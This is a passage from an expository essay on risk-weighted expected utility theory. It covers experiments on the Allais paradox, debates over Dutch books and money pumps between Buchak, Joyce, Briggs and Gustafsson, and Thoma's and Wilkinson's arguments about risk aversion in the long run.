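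More recent work shows that the pattern depends heavily on the probabilities. In 2022, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected 81 experiments from 29 studies. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed them in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, comparing the share of people who prefer A and C (the Allais pattern) with the share who prefer B and D (the opposite pattern). The Allais pattern was more common by 17 percentage points in the 34 experiments that used Allais's own probabilities, while the opposite pattern was more common by 3 points on average in the other 47.

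Even the 17-point lead may partly come from error, as McGranaghan and colleagues explain. Suppose that everyone really prefers A to B and D to C, as EU theory allows, but that people pick the wrong option 10% of the time in the first choice and 30% of the time in the second, where the options are harder to tell apart. Then 27% choose A and C (0.9 × 0.3) and 7% choose B and D (0.1 × 0.7), so the Allais pattern leads by 20 points although nobody has Allais preferences. If everyone preferred B and C, the same error rates would produce a 20-point lead for the opposite pattern.

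To avoid this bias, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 2,102 online participants how large the risky prize would have to be to make two options equally good. Errors in such answers tend to cancel out in averages. Near Allais's probabilities, a small effect in the usual direction remained, so noise is not the whole explanation. In Allais's gambles, the options differ in 11% of cases, and the riskier one wins in 10 out of every 11 of those cases. As that proportion fell, the effect shrank and then reversed, with people leaning clearly towards the opposite pattern over much of the range tested.

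This is hard to reconcile with REU as a description of behaviour. A risk-avoidant person who considers only the gamble on offer cannot prefer both B and D, whatever the probabilities, because a given fall in the chance of winning matters most when it starts from certainty. The leading descriptive theories fail as well, and McGranaghan and colleagues propose a new one, in which people trade off their total chance of winning something against the expected value of what they would win. Individuals also differ a great deal. The most common combination of preferences accounted for only 15% of observations, and about half of the variation in answers was noise. The Allais preferences now look more like a response to gambles close to the ones Allais chose than an instance of a general attitude to risk.

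People also show some of the same distortions when there is no risk. Experimenters have asked participants to value "mirrors", which are described like lotteries but pay the lottery's average for certain, so any valuation other than that average loses money. Participants nevertheless overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and even showed apparent loss aversion. If they understood what the mirrors paid, some of what economists call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of the calculation. That would weaken the evidence for both Buchak's explanation and Joyce's. It would not account for someone who says they chose A because nothing could go wrong, since that reason requires no calculation.

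### Whether people stand by their choices

Buchak divides the explanation of such data into a normative part, which describes the structure of rational preferences, and a descriptive part, which describes how people systematically depart from it. She assigns REU to the first and Joyce's two tendencies to the second. How common a choice is does not settle which part it belongs to, since many people also make the same mistakes in arithmetic. Her main empirical argument is that people keep their Allais preferences after hearing the case against them but want to correct intransitive preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. She counts it in a theory's favour if it makes sense of what people still regard as their reasons on reflection.

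Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount that Leonard Savage violated his own theory when he first met the Allais problem, then convinced himself that he had made an error. He imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets and set aside the 89 on which his choice makes no difference. On the remaining 11, he preferred the sure smaller prize to a 10-in-11 chance of the larger one, so he switched from C to D. Buchak would reply that the 89 tickets he set aside still matter.

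In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether Savage's argument persuades other people. They showed each of 29 participants an argument against the choices that person had just made, and then let them choose again. The most common response still violated independence. MacCrimmon, by contrast, found that a substantial share of his participants came to accept EU after discussing the matter with an experimenter.

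Slovic and Tversky's sample was small and the stakes were hypothetical. Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 participants and real money. At first, 60 people violated independence, split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its opposite. After reading the arguments, 61 violated it, 50 of them in the Allais pattern. Of those who began with the Allais pattern, 17 kept it and 16 switched to choices that satisfy independence. Of the 87 people who had satisfied independence, 31 moved to the Allais pattern after reading the case for it.

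Neither argument persuades people in general. The opposite of the Allais pattern, which nobody defends, mostly disappeared. This suggests that participants were responding to reasons and not just changing their minds at random. But each participant read only the argument against their own choices, and nobody was given an argument for the opposite pattern, so the design favours the Allais pattern among the remaining violations.

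Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came closer to Savage's view by asking about principles before choices. They showed 110 participants general rules, drawn with coloured circles in place of lotteries, and let them decide whether to have choices made for them according to each rule. For independence, 83% wanted this. Three quarters of these people then violated the rule in their own choices, and the experimenters showed them the conflict. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 34% of cases, gave up the rule in 16%, and left the conflict in place in 47%. Branch independence, the rule closest to the Allais problem, says that replacing one part shared by two options with another should not change a preference between them. There were only 22 conflicts with this rule. People changed their choices in 12 of them and simply dropped the rule in none.

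A follow-up with 500 online participants makes these revisions harder to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck again included an absurd control rule, which reverses what independence requires, and a quarter of participants selected it. When their choices conflicted with this rule, they changed the choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 22%, compared with 31% and 24% for independence itself. People can thus revise a choice to fit a rule out of confusion or deference as well as insight. Participants who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices. Those who scored below average were twice as likely to change their choices.

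The laboratory results lend some support to Buchak's contrast between violating independence and having intransitive preferences. Participants corrected 66% of their choices that conflicted with transitivity, about twice the rate for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that rules about mixtures of lotteries, such as independence, may simply be harder to understand.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a different result with a modified design. They left out the absurd rules, which might make the standard ones look better by comparison, and let participants revisit all their relevant choices, whether or not these broke a rule they had endorsed. They classed a violation as intentional if the person kept the choice and finally rejected the axiom, and as a mistake if the person changed the choice and endorsed the axiom. About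 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. The design follows Itzhak Gilboa's proposal that a choice is irrational for a person only if they would want to change it once they understood its implications.

By that standard, the result supports people who knowingly violate branch independence. But Herweg and colleagues also found more intentional violations than mistakes for transitivity and for indifference between lotteries with the same probabilities and prizes, both of which REU theory requires. In many of the gambles, people might also break the rules to avoid regret, a motive that REU theory does not include. If standing by a choice after reflection is enough to make it rational, REU theory is too strict as well. Otherwise, Buchak needs a further reason to permit violations of independence while forbidding the others.

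## Bets that pass up a sure gain

Philosophers also test preferences by asking whether someone who held them would throw money away, a test that does not depend on what people endorse after reflection. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each priced by the person's own standards, that together guarantee that the person loses money or passes up a sure gain. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, as a danger for anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. If you would pay 60¢ for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60¢ for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, a bookie can sell you both, and you will have paid $1.20 for a certain $1.

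You could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, or by never meeting such a bookie. So many philosophers treat the loss as a sign of inconsistency rather than the problem itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Ramsey complained that an inconsistent person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him".

An REU maximizer's beliefs obey the laws of probability, but their prices for single bets do not add up as probabilities do. Someone who values money linearly will pay at most r(p) dollars for a bet that pays $1 with probability p. To sell the same bet, they need at least 1 − r(1 − p) dollars, because the event is now the bad outcome for them. For an EU maximizer with linear utility, both prices equal p dollars. With r(p) = p², an REU maximizer would buy a bet on a coin flip for at most 25¢ and sell it for at least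 75¢.

A risk-inclined person can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. With r(p) = p^0.5, they would pay 70.7¢ for a bet that pays $1 on heads and the same for one that pays $1 on tails, spending $1.41 for a certain dollar. Risk-avoidant people are safe from this loss, but they may refuse bets that would together guarantee a gain.

### Jacob and the two bookies

Joyce's commentary includes an example of this, which Buchak describes in her replies, quoting him at length. Jacob values money linearly and has r(p) = p². One bookie offers to sell him a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 happens, at a price of 10¢. A second bookie will buy the same bet from him for 50¢. If Jacob accepts both offers, the bets cancel out and he is 40¢ richer whatever happens.

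Taken alone, the first bet is worth 0.3² = 0.09 to him, so he would pay at most 9¢ for it. Issuing the bet has an REU of −1 + 0.7² = −0.51, so he would accept no less than 51¢ to issue it. He refuses both offers because the first price is a penny too high and the second a penny too low. An EU maximizer with linear utility values the bet at 30¢ whether buying or issuing it, and so accepts both offers.

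The argument assumes that Jacob should price each bet separately, so that the price he demands at the second shop does not depend on what happened at the first. Joyce calls this the package principle. Buchak rejects it because a bet's value depends on what one already holds. If Jacob owns the first bet, he has a prospect worth 9¢. Issuing the second bet cancels the first and leaves him with no risk, so it costs him only 9¢, and the bookie is paying 50¢.

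Bets can also interact under EU theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 wagers but not both. An EU theorist can explain this by the special value of the last $2. Jacob's bets interact even though every dollar is worth the same to him.

### What a held bet is worth

In the passages that Buchak quotes, Joyce argues that the 9¢ price conflicts with REU theory. Suppose Jacob has paid 9¢ for the first bet, so he will end up either 91¢ ahead or 9¢ behind. He would pay nothing to acquire that position, and Joyce thinks Buchak treats it as worthless for this reason. But Jacob already has it, so Joyce values it at the price for which Jacob would sell it. Joyce puts that price at 42¢ and holds that Jacob would be giving up value if he accepted less.

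Buchak replies that the 42¢ figure applies to someone with no other bets. For that person, the reverse position loses 91¢ with probability 0.3 and gains 9¢ otherwise, so its REU is −0.91 + 0.7² = −0.42. For Jacob, the reverse position cancels a risk he already has. It takes him from a gamble worth 0 to a certain 0, so he would sell the bet back for the 9¢ he paid.

Buchak is right about this, because REU applies to everything a person might end up with, not to each change separately. The gap between Jacob's prices is therefore not an endowment effect. He demands 51¢ to issue a bet he does not own, but only 9¢ to give up one he owns.

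Joyce also objects that Jacob will never own the first bet. It costs a penny more than he thinks it is worth, so he declines it and reaches the second shop with nothing. His price there is still 51¢. Joyce expects Buchak to say that this price falls to 9¢ once Jacob has declined the first bet, but objects that declining a bet leaves a person's assets unchanged, so it cannot sensibly change the value of later bets.

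Buchak agrees, but thinks Jacob should buy the first bet because he knows the second offer is coming. He has four plans to compare.

| Plan | Possible results | REU |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first offer | +90¢ (probability 0.3) or −10¢ (0.7) | −1¢ |
| Accept only the second offer | −50¢ (0.3) or +50¢ (0.7) | −1¢ |
| Accept neither | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Accept both | +40¢ for certain | 40¢ |

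Jacob would go wrong only if he were myopic, that is, if he made each choice as if it were the only one he would face. Buchak says that defenders of EU theory have to reject myopia too, as an example with larger sums shows. Suppose an EU maximizer has $100,000 and their utility is the logarithm of wealth. They would pay at most about $20,300 for a bet that pays $90,000 with probability 0.3, and would need at least about $37,500 to issue it. If one bookie sells the bet for $25,000 and another buys it for $35,000, a myopic EU maximizer refuses both offers and forgoes a sure $10,000. This problem almost disappears for an EU maximizer when the stakes are small, but Jacob faces it even with pennies.

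### An uncertain second offer

Jacob may not know whether the second bookie will make an offer. Suppose that the offer comes with probability q, independently of the event, and that he will accept it if he has bought the first bet. Buying that bet then leaves him 10¢ down with probability 0.7(1 − q), 40¢ up with probability q, and 90¢ up with probability 0.3(1 − q). He is sure of at least −10¢, has a 0.3 + 0.7q chance of doing at least 50¢ better, and has a 0.3(1 − q) chance of another 50¢. So

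REU = −0.10 + 0.50(0.3 + 0.7q)² + 0.50(0.3 − 0.3q)² = −0.01 + 0.12q + 0.29q²

Declining the first bet is worth 0, since he would then refuse the second offer as well. The expression above is positive when q is more than about 0.071, so he buys the first bet if the chance of the second offer is above about 7%. The correct calculation keeps all three outcomes separate. If he first reduced the case without a second offer to its own value of −1¢, he would get −0.01 + 0.41q² and would not buy until the chance reached about 16%.

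If the chance is below 7%, Jacob declines the first bet, and he misses out on 40¢ if the second bookie turns up. Buchak argues that this is not irrational by his own standards, because he never sees a sure gain and rejects the steps towards it. Before he declines, he does not know that buying the bet would lead to free money, and afterwards there is no free money left to refuse.

This is a reasonable defence, since people often miss opportunities they had no good reason to expect. But an EU maximizer with linear utility doesn't need it. They buy the first bet anyway, because it offers 30¢ of expected value for 10¢.

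### Plans that a later self would abandon

Once Jacob has bought the first bet, he is glad to accept the second offer, so he easily keeps to his plan. REU maximizers fare worse in some other sequences, such as one Briggs describes in which the person can learn something before making an Allais choice. This example is easy to reconstruct with gambles A and B, r(p) = p² and utilities 0, 1 and 2 for the prizes.

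Before the person chooses, someone offers to tell them whether the 89% event has happened and to add a bonus worth 0.005 in utility whichever gamble they then take. If the event has not happened, the person would choose B, which is then worth more than A, as in Ahmed's argument. Before they learn anything, accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing B with the bonus, which is worth 0.9951. A without the bonus is worth 1, so the person refuses the offer, even though accepting it and still taking A would be worth 1.005.

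In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs a sequence of choices in which anyone with the Allais preferences pays for something they could have kept for free. They start with a ticket that gives them gamble D if a coin lands heads and gamble B if it lands tails. After the toss, they can pay a small fee to swap D for C, or B for A. They prefer C to D and A to B, so they will swap either way.

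But C on heads and A on tails offer the same overall chances as the original ticket, namely 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, the swaps therefore just waste the fee. The person foresees making them anyway, and so accepts an offer to cancel them for a smaller fee, though refusing every offer would have kept the original ticket without any fee. Foresight saves Jacob from his Dutch book, but here it leads the person to pay. With r(p) = p², this works for any swap fee below 0.0079 in utility.

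Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational person treats each new choice as if the sequence began there, and predicts that they will do the same later. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. The alternative is resolute choice, in which a person adopts the best plan at the start and follows it even if they later prefer something else. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that REU maximizers can be rational under either approach.

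She thinks that sophisticated choice makes sense only if a person at different times is like a series of different people. The present self then can't choose for the later self any more than for a stranger, so A with the bonus was never an option for anyone at any one time. When two people each respond as well as they can to the other and both end up worse off than necessary, game theorists usually call the result unfortunate but neither person irrational. Briggs replies that an option can be available if the person can take each step toward it, even if they can't choose it all at once.

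Buchak's excuse for Jacob does not help here, because this person knows about the bonus from the start and turns it down. Her defence of sophisticated REU maximizers depends entirely on the claim that A with the bonus was not available. She accepts that people must reject REU theory if they both endorse sophisticated choice and think it irrational to end up with less than they could have had, but she thinks these two commitments do not fit together.

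Resolute choice avoids the loss, but a person who accepts the bonus and then learns that the 89% event has not happened must keep to A although they now prefer B. Gustafsson argues that this is irrational, since a preference between fully described options already reflects everything the person cares about. The plan was good to adopt, but that is no reason to follow it once a better option is available.

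Gustafsson also rejects ways of making the person's preferences agree with the plan. A person who changes their preferences to fit it concedes that the original ones were at fault. If they instead come to care about keeping plans for its own sake, they give weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.

Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) had already suggested an answer to the charge of acting against one's preferences. On Buchak's view, only the utilities of outcomes express a person's goals, and the risk function concerns how they pursue those goals. Someone can therefore act against a later preference between gambles without acting against their goals. This answer works only if that division holds, and Gustafsson would object that a preference between gambles also expresses what the person now wants, all things considered.

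Both of Buchak's defences would also work for intransitive preferences, which she considers irrational. Gustafsson shows that people with such preferences can also end up paying for something they could have kept, and that they can avoid this by being resolute. If they are sophisticated, they can say that the better plan was never available. Buchak therefore needs another argument for requiring transitivity.

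### Planning over a whole life

Buchak's reply to Joyce commits her to the view that the price of a bet depends on the other bets a person expects to face. Thoma argues that this creates a new problem for REU theory, because everyone expects to face very many bets.

Thoma begins with a story from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. REU theory seems to explain this well. If the colleague values money linearly and has r(p) = p², one bet is worth −$25 to him and two −$12.50, but three are worth $9.38. A hundred are worth about $4,155 (Thoma gives $4,004.56), and their expected gain is $5,000.

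Now suppose the colleague faces the same bet once a day for a hundred days. If he is sophisticated, he will refuse the last bet, so he has no reason to accept the one before it, and by the same reasoning he refuses them all. If he is resolute, he accepts every bet. Thoma points out that ordinary life is full of similar gambles, such as relying on an unpunctual train or trying an unpredictable restaurant. A resolute person who considers them all together will accept most of the favourable ones. Buchak proved that the average REU of a gamble approaches its EU as someone repeats it independently.

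On small stakes, then, a resolute REU maximizer behaves almost like an EU maximizer, and the theory no longer justifies an ordinary person's refusal of a single bet. Thoma adds that sophisticated people may behave the same way if they never know which gamble will be the last, because they cannot reason backwards from the end.

A defender of Buchak's theory could let people consider only a few choices at a time, or allow them to be resolute only on some occasions. Thoma replies that the risk function would then explain very little. The same colleague refuses his bets if he considers them two at a time and accepts them if he considers three at a time. Buchak wanted the function to represent a steady trait such as prudence, but it would be compatible with almost any pattern of behaviour.

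In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson answers that the two theories still disagree in many practical cases. These include choices between options with equal expected value, choices with very high stakes and choices near the end of life. The theories also disagree for people with some attitudes to risk.

Wilkinson's main example compares two ways to donate $50. One cures one person of blindness for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson says that with r(p) = p², the risky donation becomes better once the donor makes the choice at least 11 times, but the correct number is roughly 320,000. With this risk function, REU is the expected value of the worse of two draws, so n risky donations are worth about 1.01n − 5.67√n cures, which exceeds n only above that number. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, because 320,000 is far more donations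 than anyone makes in a lifetime.

Samuelson's colleague therefore reaches the long run after three bets, while the donor never reaches it. Thoma's claim that the theories nearly agree applies only to small stakes, so it does not cover a single choice between millions, such as the one between A and B. About that kind of choice, Thoma says only that REU theorists still have to show that the person would prefer A even after taking into account the other risky choices in their life.
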